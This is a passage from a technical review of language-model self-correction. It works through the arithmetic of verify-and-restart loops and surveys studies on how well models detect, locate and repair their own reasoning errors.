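The denominator is the average chance that the monitor accepts an attempt. The expression exceeds p exactly when the monitor accepts right answers at a higher rate than this average, that is, when t > f. The Markov limit r/(r + h) doesn't apply here because an accepted answer leaves the loop, so a later false alarm can't change it.

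Suppose a reasoner is right 60 percent of the time, and its monitor has a recall of 68 percent and a false-alarm rate of 33 percent. An attempt is right and accepted with probability 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.402, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128. Final accuracy is 0.402/0.530, or about 76 percent, which is a good improvement for a monitor that misses about a third of errors and rejects a third of right answers. The loop needs 1/0.530, or about 1.9, attempts on average.

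Real loops limit the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) covers the case where the system gives no answer if every attempt fails the check. The success rate is then the result of the formula above times the chance that the monitor accepts at least one attempt. In the example, three attempts would give a success rate of 68 percent, compared with about 72 percent for a loop that returns its last attempt even if it fails the check. In that second kind of loop, the first restart adds 8.4 points, the second adds about 4, and all further restarts together could add only about 3.5. Checking the last permitted attempt is unnecessary there, since the loop returns it either way.

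Restarting can't raise accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are right. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about programs that pass incomplete unit tests. Resampling doesn't stop these tests from accepting some wrong programs. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they included a penalty for returning a wrong program.

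*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) turned the ceiling into a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the reasoner's own accuracy. The paper tested the measure by pairing 12 models with one another as reasoner and monitor, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted which pairs would improve most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers.

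Restarting backfires when the reasoner and the monitor tend to make the same mistake. For example, on a question with a popular wrong answer, the reasoner might be right only 20 percent of the time, and the monitor might flag 20 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability 0.14, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.64. Final accuracy is 0.14/0.78, or about 18 percent, slightly below the 20 percent for a single attempt. The loop also stops after 1.3 attempts on average, so a developer looking only at its traces would see little sign of trouble.

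Running the monitor several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't necessarily fix this. If the checks are independent, the majority of many checks will almost always be the verdict that is more likely on each one. In the example with 60 percent accuracy, this would flag nearly every wrong answer and accept nearly every right one. In the example with the popular wrong answer, it would accept right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy would return to 20 percent.

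Repeated checks can lower the ceiling on accuracy. Iyengar shows that this happens when a majority vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Language models acting as judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

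### When the rates vary

The restart formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p, t and f are the same for every question. If questions differ in difficulty, p varies even when the monitor is equally reliable on all of them. Suppose the reasoner gets half of the questions right on every attempt and the other half wrong on every attempt, so its average accuracy is 50 percent. For a monitor with a recall of 68 percent and a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, the formula gives an accuracy of 68 percent after restarting. Actual accuracy stays at 50 percent because restarting never changes whether an answer is right.

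Iyengar found a milder version of this in a sample of 128 MATH problems. Averaged across the problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27 percent of its tries. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Averaging over different kinds of questions can also make a loop look less useful than it is. Suppose half the questions have a single-try accuracy of 60 percent and half have a popular wrong answer, as in the two worked examples. Accuracy starts at 40 percent, and restarting raises it to 47 percent, the average of 76 and 18. But a developer who measured the monitor on the whole mixture would find a recall of 36 percent and a false-alarm rate of 32 percent, and the formula would then give only 41 percent. This estimate is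 too low because pooling gives extra weight to the questions where the monitor accepts answers most readily, and in this mixture restarting lowers accuracy on those questions.

Verifier gain pools the questions in a benchmark in the same way. The correlation that Lu and colleagues found shows that verifier gain ranks pairs of models well, but not that it predicts the size of the improvement. Applying the formula to each question or group of questions and averaging the results avoids the error from pooling, but requires many more samples.

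Recovery and harm rates also predict accuracy less well when the mix of problems changes. In one of Reitich's experiments, Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2. The problems ranged over five levels of nesting. Rates averaged over all levels predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points, as long as the mix of levels stayed the same. When Reitich reweighted the test to one level at a time, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

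Variation between questions can also make the rates change from round to round. One round of revision can't show whether Llama-3.1-8B's 35 percent recovery rate means that every wrong answer has a 35 percent chance of recovering on each pass, or that 381 wrong answers always recover when revised and the other 708 never do. In the second case, the first pass makes every possible repair. If revision also harms the same 44 questions every time, accuracy stays at 43.0 percent on the second pass, whereas the Markov model predicts 54.7 percent.

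Yang and colleagues checked that their rates stayed roughly constant over successive rounds, but only for one simple prompt. Reitich tested a chain of two different steps, in which Mistral answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the result. Reitich multiplied the rates for the two steps, assuming that only the correctness of the intermediate answer matters. The product was close to the measured outcome on average but off by as much as 13 percentage points for one group of problems. Rates from the first pass may not hold for later ones, so anyone who plans to run three passes should measure all three.

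## Can a model tell when its own answer is wrong?

Language models can usually tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but how much better varies widely with the model and the task. In studies that measured error detection, monitors caught from about 10 to 80 percent of errors. Several well-known studies never tested how many right answers the monitor would wrongly flag.

A monitor's report can draw on three abilities: noticing that an answer is wrong (*detection*), finding the first faulty step (*location*), and producing a right answer (*repair*). In the gardener example, a monitor might suspect that 8 is wrong without seeing that the division counts the gaps between trees. A model might also solve the problem again and reach 9 without noticing the original mistake.

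### Detection, location and repair

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve simple puzzles step by step, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. They then recorded where the first mistake was in each of the 2,186 solutions, most of which had wrong answers. On four of the five tasks, people with no special expertise marked the mistakes and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

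Five models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, getting exactly the right answer on 52.9 percent of the solutions. GPT-3.5 never got above 15 percent. To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it continue from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few right answers turned wrong. They concluded that self-correction failed because models couldn't find their mistakes, not because they couldn't fix them.

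These models are several generations old, and four of the five checked another model's work. The repair test also gave the models extra help, because a prompt that gives the location of a mistake reveals that there is one.

Checking each step in a separate call made the models much more likely to flag solutions that contained no mistake. This finding should apply to newer models too, because a long solution gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, and these false alarms are independent, it will flag about 40 percent of flawless ten-step solutions.

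A model can struggle to locate an error even when it is easy to tell that there is one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a correct solution in the prompt and asked them to find the first error in a student's solution. Comparing the two final answers is enough to show that the student went wrong, but the models still had trouble finding where.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured how well models detect and fix their own mistakes. Three models attempted the same 500 grade-school word problems, chosen for their length and number of steps. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct. In a separate test, each model had to check its wrong solutions and fix any errors, either unaided or with its own guess about which step was wrong.

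| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired unaided | Repaired with its own guess at the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10 percent of its wrong solutions but repaired 29 percent. The repair prompt has the model work through the problem again, and a second attempt can succeed even if the model didn't notice an error in the first. A loop that revises only flagged answers would miss most of those repairs.

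GPT-3.5's detection rate looks impressive, but Li asked about wrong solutions only, so the figure means little without a false-alarm rate.

Hints about an error's location made two of Li's three models clearly worse at repairs. Li reports that the hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. These results don't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location. Li's hints were the model's own guesses, and a wrong guess directs the model to a correct step.

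### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

DeepSeek was the most accurate of Li's three models but fixed the smallest share of its own errors without help. Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models mostly make arithmetic mistakes, which they can fix by checking their work.

DeepSeek's errors seem to have been harder to repair than the other two models' errors, though the result for a single attempt is too weak to show this. The other two models together repaired 88 of 316 wrong solutions, or 28 percent. At that rate DeepSeek would have repaired about 8 of its 30. It repaired 5, and the difference could easily be chance. A test with up to three rounds of checking and solving again gives stronger evidence. DeepSeek repaired 6 of its 30 errors in that test, while the other two repaired 204 of 316.

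A strong model has already solved the easier problems, so the ones it still gets wrong are probably harder on average, but its errors aren't necessarily deeper. If the answer key contains mistakes, they will also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, and checking can't fix those. The evidence about types of error is also thin, because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's labels don't cover all 30 of its errors, since the published shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30.

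Zhang's results, described earlier, suggest the opposite, because the far more accurate of the two models corrected a larger share of its wrong answers. A better test of Li's claim would compare many more models on problems that all of them got wrong.

### Why models overlook their own mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made a mistake. In one version of the test, the user's message contains an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other version, the same error is already in the model's own answer, and the model continues writing from there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the relative drop in success:

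blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's answer) / (success with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. This is the proportional drop in a model's recovery rate when errors are in its own answer instead of a user message, not the share of its own errors that it misses. A model that recovers from 60 percent of the errors in user messages would, with this blind spot, recover from about 21 percent of the same errors in its own answer and miss the other 79 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot, at 41.4 percent.

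Tsui traces the effect to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could often fix the error when prompted to reconsider. But every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

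Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones, because many are mistakes the model wouldn't have made. Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. In a pipeline, a separate monitor call usually receives the answer in its prompt, much as if a user had written it. Such a loop therefore already avoids most of the blind spot, but it still misses the great majority of natural errors.

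*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same problem. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

In a further test, the six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. All of them accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each monitor was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a monitor that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

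The prompts didn't say who wrote each answer, so the most likely cause is that a model that misreads an image once will misread it again. Checking which lung a shadow is on, for example, requires reading the scan the same way as answering the question did. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0 percent of the cases they had first gotten wrong. Jin and colleagues then used these monitors in a five-round loop, which corrected at most 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers on any dataset. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent.

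### Frontier models as graders of proofs

Larger models do much better, at least in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the leading models, on 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, counting a step as wrong if it lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, only 4 of 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were fully correct.

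Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models grade the same solutions. They report the ordinary mean (balanced accuracy) and the harmonic mean of recall and specificity. The first two columns of the table give recall and specificity as calculated from these means, assuming that specificity is the higher rate, since most of the graders were too lenient. The other two columns give balanced accuracy, on which a monitor that never reports an error scores 50.

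| Monitor | Bad steps flagged | Good steps accepted | Judging the whole solution | Locating the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 95% | 81.9 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 97% | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% | 58.9 | 52.4 |

The weaker monitors failed by accepting almost everything. One of them, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a proof step that treated an equation as true in general after showing it only at a single point.

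Monitors were again much worse at locating the first error than at detecting that there was one. Some monitors located it better when they judged every step and the program took the first one marked wrong than when they were asked directly for the first error. GPT-5's location score rose from 70.6 to 76.7 with this method and Gemini's from 52.5 to 66.1, but some weaker models did no better or got worse.

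Gemini accepted 92.9 percent of the good steps in its own solutions and 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's. It also missed bad steps most often in its own solutions. This could reflect a bias toward its own work, but GPT-5 also missed bad steps most often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it later graded correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a monitor that accepted every step would grade correctly exactly the share of steps that were right, so the comparison shows only that these models nearly always did better than approving everything.

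### How high accuracy can hide missed errors

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade individual steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. Human experts had rated 91.6 percent of the steps as sound, and GPT-5-mini was too strict. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini this in the prompt, for instance by stating that it rated 83.1 percent of steps correct when the true rate was 91.3 percent, and had it grade the steps again. Its accuracy rose from 79.0 to 85.7 percent.

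The paper also gives an F1 score for unsound steps, which combines recall with the share of flags that are justified. The F1 score and accuracy together are enough to estimate how many of every 1,000 steps were rightly flagged, wrongly flagged or missed.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps flagged, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |
| Sound steps flagged, out of 916 | 144 | 76 |
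| Steps graded correctly | 790 | 857 |

All of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. After the feedback, GPT-5-mini still caught only a fifth of the unsound steps, and about four in five of the steps it flagged were sound. A monitor that never raised a flag would have scored 91.6 percent.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback changed the monitor's threshold, meaning how much doubt it takes to raise a flag, but did not make the monitor better at separating sound steps from unsound ones. On a sample with equal numbers of each, accuracy rose only from 57.1 to 58.3 percent.

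The false alarms were also concentrated late in the solutions. In the last fifth of each solution, GPT-5-mini originally rated 59.9 percent of the steps as sound, while the experts rated 92.1 percent that way. A loop that works on long solutions could therefore raise most of its false alarms in the final steps.

In Hard2Verify, the same model flagged about 67 percent of bad steps. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. Pandit and colleagues counted every step that built on a mistake as wrong, so one error could produce a run of bad steps. Murugaboopathy and colleagues included steps that the experts had rated neutral among the unsound ones, and a monitor may find nothing to object to in a neutral step. Pandit and colleagues also used the highest reasoning setting. A developer can't assume that a recall figure from one benchmark holds for another task, even with the same model.

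### When a challenge turns right answers wrong

The best-known evidence on false alarms is *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), which tested ten models on seven classification tasks and challenged each answer with a phrase like "Are you sure?". Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17 points on average. Laban and colleagues call this the FlipFlop effect.

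Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes carried some information about which answers were wrong. Accuracy still fell because most answers were right at the start. GPT-4 began at 88.4 percent accuracy and changed 10.4 percent of its right answers and 30.3 percent of its wrong ones. Changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, and changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5 points, if every one became right. The measured net loss was 6.4 points.

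Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average when the challenge was "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" Telling the reasoner that its answer is wrong is similar to the second, stronger challenge, so a false alarm may do more harm if the restart prompt mentions it. However, all ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to abandon correct answers.

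Later work also found that the prompt matters. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), self-correction improved all four models tested when the prompt didn't hint that the answer was wrong. Prompts that encouraged a change could lower accuracy. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Qingjie Zhang and colleagues in which models also changed right answers to wrong ones, partly because of biased prompts.

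*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides self-correction into confidence, which shows up as a low harm rate, and critique, which shows up as a high recovery rate. Using prompts or worked examples to change a model's behaviour improved one ability at the expense of the other. A prompt that tells a model to be more critical may therefore lead it to fix more wrong answers but also spoil more right ones.

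Models can raise false alarms without any challenge from a user. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to draw a box around an object, look at the box on the image and refine it. About 80 percent of the first boxes were right. But when the researchers asked the model whether its boxes were correct, it gave "yes" an average probability of only about 0.40. The correlation between that probability and the quality of the box was about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

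The model did worse when it used these judgments than when it kept its first answer. After one kind of training, keeping the box with the highest probability gave an accuracy of 72.3 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for the first box. After another kind, the figures were 76.2 and 79.4 percent. In another test, the researchers drew the correct box on the image and the model's next attempt barely improved, so it seems to have made little use of the image it was supposed to check.

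This monitor flagged too many correct answers, while the medical-image monitors missed too many errors. A different threshold would change the mix of misses and false alarms, but none of these monitors was good at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

### Which remedies reduce both misses and false alarms?

The simplest remedy is to review the answer in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat every alternative. Song later found that one run's records couldn't be verified, removed that run and tested the averages across runs. A fresh session still beat a second review in the same session, but its advantage over a single review in the same session could be chance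 (p = 0.26).

Even this comparison is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real errors that nobody had planted. None of the four kinds of review found more than 28.3 percent of the planted errors on average.

The evidence is better for using a different model as the monitor. Jin and colleagues' odds ratios imply that it would catch more errors, and Lu and colleagues' 12-model test, described earlier, found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers. But the second model has to be capable enough to find the errors. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors in stronger models' proofs. A different monitor may also raise more false alarms. Gemini rejected more correct steps in GPT-5's proofs than in its own. Jin and colleagues'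 test couldn't detect false alarms because it compared models only on wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues also designed a remedy, MirageCheck, which uses only the original model to recheck answers that the monitor has accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the two answers differ, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, so that it has something smaller and more concrete to check than the whole problem. The model answers that question in a fresh call, without seeing either answer, and the program keeps the accepted answer only if this observation supports it.

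More reasoning per check also helps. In Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, increased the harmonic mean of its two rates from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by a smaller model made almost no difference. That fits the earlier calculation, in which repeated checks mostly make the same mistakes.

Structured checking prompts have a more mixed record. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models plan a solution, monitor their progress and evaluate the result. In a sample of solutions that people read, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, repaired 12 of 24 errors with the structured prompt and 7 of 43 with ordinary prompts. The models noticed errors about as often either way, and the main difference was in diagnosing what had gone wrong. The samples are small, and Elenjical and colleagues don't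 report a false-alarm rate.

The same prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 80.7 to 69.6 percent, while Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length before answering, stayed at about 92 percent. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the prompt's structure distracted the weaker model from the math. GPT-4o-mini corrected almost no errors with Liu and Meng's "verify-first" prompt, described earlier.

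The table shows how results change when the remedy replaces the comparison method. The percentages for Jin and colleagues are calculated from their averages for each dataset, which imply a larger effect for MirageCheck than the one given in their abstract.

| Remedy | Source | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session instead of one review in the same session | Song | 28% → 27% | 4.2 → 3.1 per document |
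| Fresh session instead of a second review in the same session | Song | 23% → 27% | 4.4 → 3.1 per document |
| Answering again without seeing the first answer | Jin and colleagues | 27% → 10% | 16% → 5% |
| MirageCheck | Jin and colleagues | 27% → 60% | 16% → 38% |
| Telling the monitor how strict it is | Murugaboopathy and colleagues | 21% → 20% | 16% → 8% |
| Structured checking prompt | Elenjical and colleagues | 28% → 58% (correctly diagnosed) | Not measured |

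MirageCheck catches more than twice as many errors as plain checking, but it also more than doubles the false alarms. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the reasoner is right. The models in that study averaged about 41 percent accuracy, so out of 1,000 answers MirageCheck would flag about 356 wrong ones and 157 right ones. For a model with 80 percent accuracy and the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would flag about 121 wrong answers and 304 right ones. In the study's five-round loop, MirageCheck prevented accuracy from falling but did not meaningfully raise it above about 41 percent.

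## Does self-correction without outside feedback raise accuracy?

With a neutral prompt, asking a model to revise its own answers usually changes its accuracy on question-answering benchmarks by a few points at most. Revision helps much more on problems where a proposed answer is easy to check. A prompt that hints at a mistake can lower accuracy by 10 points or more. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about self-correction partly because they tested different tasks, prompts and starting points.

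### The 2023 result

Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on an oracle label to decide when to stop, as Reflexion did on its Wikipedia questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gains remained without oracle labels. They used three datasets where earlier studies had reported gains: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion test, which the models now had to answer from memory.

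The model answered each question, criticised its answer, and then answered again with the critique in its prompt. For GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, the critique prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In one version of the loop, the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

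| Model and dataset | First answer | With oracle | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

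Accuracy rose in all six cases with the oracle, but without it, accuracy after two rounds was below the starting level in all six. Some of these losses are tiny. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the CommonSenseQA questions, so its 2-point loss there amounts to four questions.

The oracle results also overstate what the critiques contributed. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried, and stopped at the right one, would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent. The loop reached 89.7 percent.

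Huang and colleagues think GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so far on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them. They also tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, at a temperature of zero. Llama-2's accuracy still fell by between 20 and 32 points over two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo did best when asked to verify its answer and explain, but it still finished below its starting score on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, by only one question in 200.

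A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. One Self-Refine test asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, and the feedback pointed out the missing ones. Self-Refine raised coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 percent of the words in a single call, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent.

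They limited their conclusion to reasoning. Models may be better at judging whether an answer is offensive or in the wrong style, and revision may help more there.

### Debate among copies of one model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5, using all of GSM8K instead of 100 questions. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. The table compares debate with majority voting over the same number of responses.

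| Responses per question | Debate | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate looks slightly better than voting if voting uses only three responses, one for each copy of the model in the debate. When both methods use the same number of responses, debate does worse, and the second round of debate did not improve accuracy.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. It assumes that each copy has a degree of belief in every possible answer and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing the other copies' answers. In this model, a copy's expected belief in the right answer is the same after a round of debate as before (a martingale). The copies may come to agree, but on average they get no closer to the right answer. By contrast, a vote over independent answers does better than a single answer when the right answer is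 the most likely one.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues. They model debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the answers and prove that it can beat voting under certain conditions. The experiments favour voting or give debate little advantage. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds of discussion before the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that, with equal budgets, debate beat voting only slightly on average, and many wins and losses cancelled out.

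A pipeline can also combine revision with voting, without debate. The method in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) revises several samples separately and then takes the most common answer. If revision makes one right answer wrong, the others can outvote it.

### The reply: neutral prompts

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* attributes the losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments to biased prompts and to temperatures above zero. It compares three sets of prompts at a temperature of zero. One used the "find problems" wording, another asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both wordings and asked whether the response was the most appropriate one. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

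| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The prompt's wording causes most of the accuracy loss. Temperature matters less, since Huang and colleagues found that accuracy also fell at temperature zero, and GPT-4-Turbo's results here barely changed with temperature. GPT-3.5 was more sensitive, apparently because it tended to give its verdict before its reasons. A verdict given without reasons is less certain, so random sampling is more likely to change it.

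But neutral prompts raised the averages by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, the two large datasets that both papers used, GPT-3.5 answered five more of the 2,540 questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo gained half a point on GSM8K, whereas it lost half a point with Huang and colleagues' mildest prompt. With mild prompts, the two papers' results on these datasets are nearly the same, even though their titles contradict each other.

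Another of the experiments suggests that small gains from self-correction can come from reasoning that the first prompt didn't ask for. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent on CommonSenseQA when the first prompt didn't ask for reasoning, and 75.92 percent after a revision in which it reasoned before giving a verdict. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt, with no revision, also gave 75.92 percent.

The same paper reports larger gains for larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family, but this may be an artefact. The 14-billion-parameter model started at 74.5 percent on GSM8K, more than 10 points below the 3-billion-parameter model, and revision raised its score to 88.6 percent. Even the "find problems" prompt raised it to 86.2 percent. The larger model's first answers probably had a fault, such as a formatting error, that almost any second attempt would fix.

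Later tests confirm that suggesting to a model that it made a mistake can lead it to abandon right answers. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 overturned up to 20 percent of its right answers after a prompt that said it had been wrong. It overturned none when the prompt critiqued its reasoning without saying so, although the test covered only 20 right answers per model. Neutral prompts can also lower accuracy. Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and all five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least.

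### CorrectBench

Recent work covers more methods and models. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, built CorrectBench, which tests 11 correction methods on everyday and scientific knowledge, mathematics and code. Four of the methods use no outside information:

- RCI uses the same "find problems" prompt as Huang and colleagues.
- Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions that would check its answer, answer them separately and then revise.
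- Self-Refine is the method described earlier.
- Reflexion appears here in a version without tools.

The table gives the change in percentage points from a plain prompt, averaged over nine models. Each dataset has about 100 questions. AQUA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (accuracy) | 80.8 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
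| Chain of thought, no revision | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −12.6 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 | – |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 | – |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on hard problems, but some of the figures support this less well than they seem to. On GSM8K, Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine raised accuracy by over 5 points, but so did a single prompt for step-by-step reasoning, with no revision. RCI starts with such a prompt, yet its final score was 5 points lower than that of step-by-step reasoning alone.

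The GPQA gains are the largest and the hardest to trust. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, but the models averaged 18.6 percent with the plain prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5. Scores this low suggest that many first answers failed for reasons other than scientific mistakes, and a second attempt may have fixed those failures. On code, nearly all of Chain-of-Verification's average gain comes from one model, QwQ-32B, which rose from 19.9 to 56.7 percent. The other eight models gained 0.2 points on average.

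Tie and colleagues attribute Reflexion's losses to the missing tools. The published prompt may be another cause, because it tells the model that it has already tried the question and failed. If the loop also used this prompt after correct answers, the model was wrongly told that each of those answers had failed.

Tie and colleagues also found that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification corrected 52.1 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones. At those rates, the corrections and new errors cancel out when initial accuracy is 88.6 percent. Claude started at 88.3 percent, so it gained only 0.2 points.

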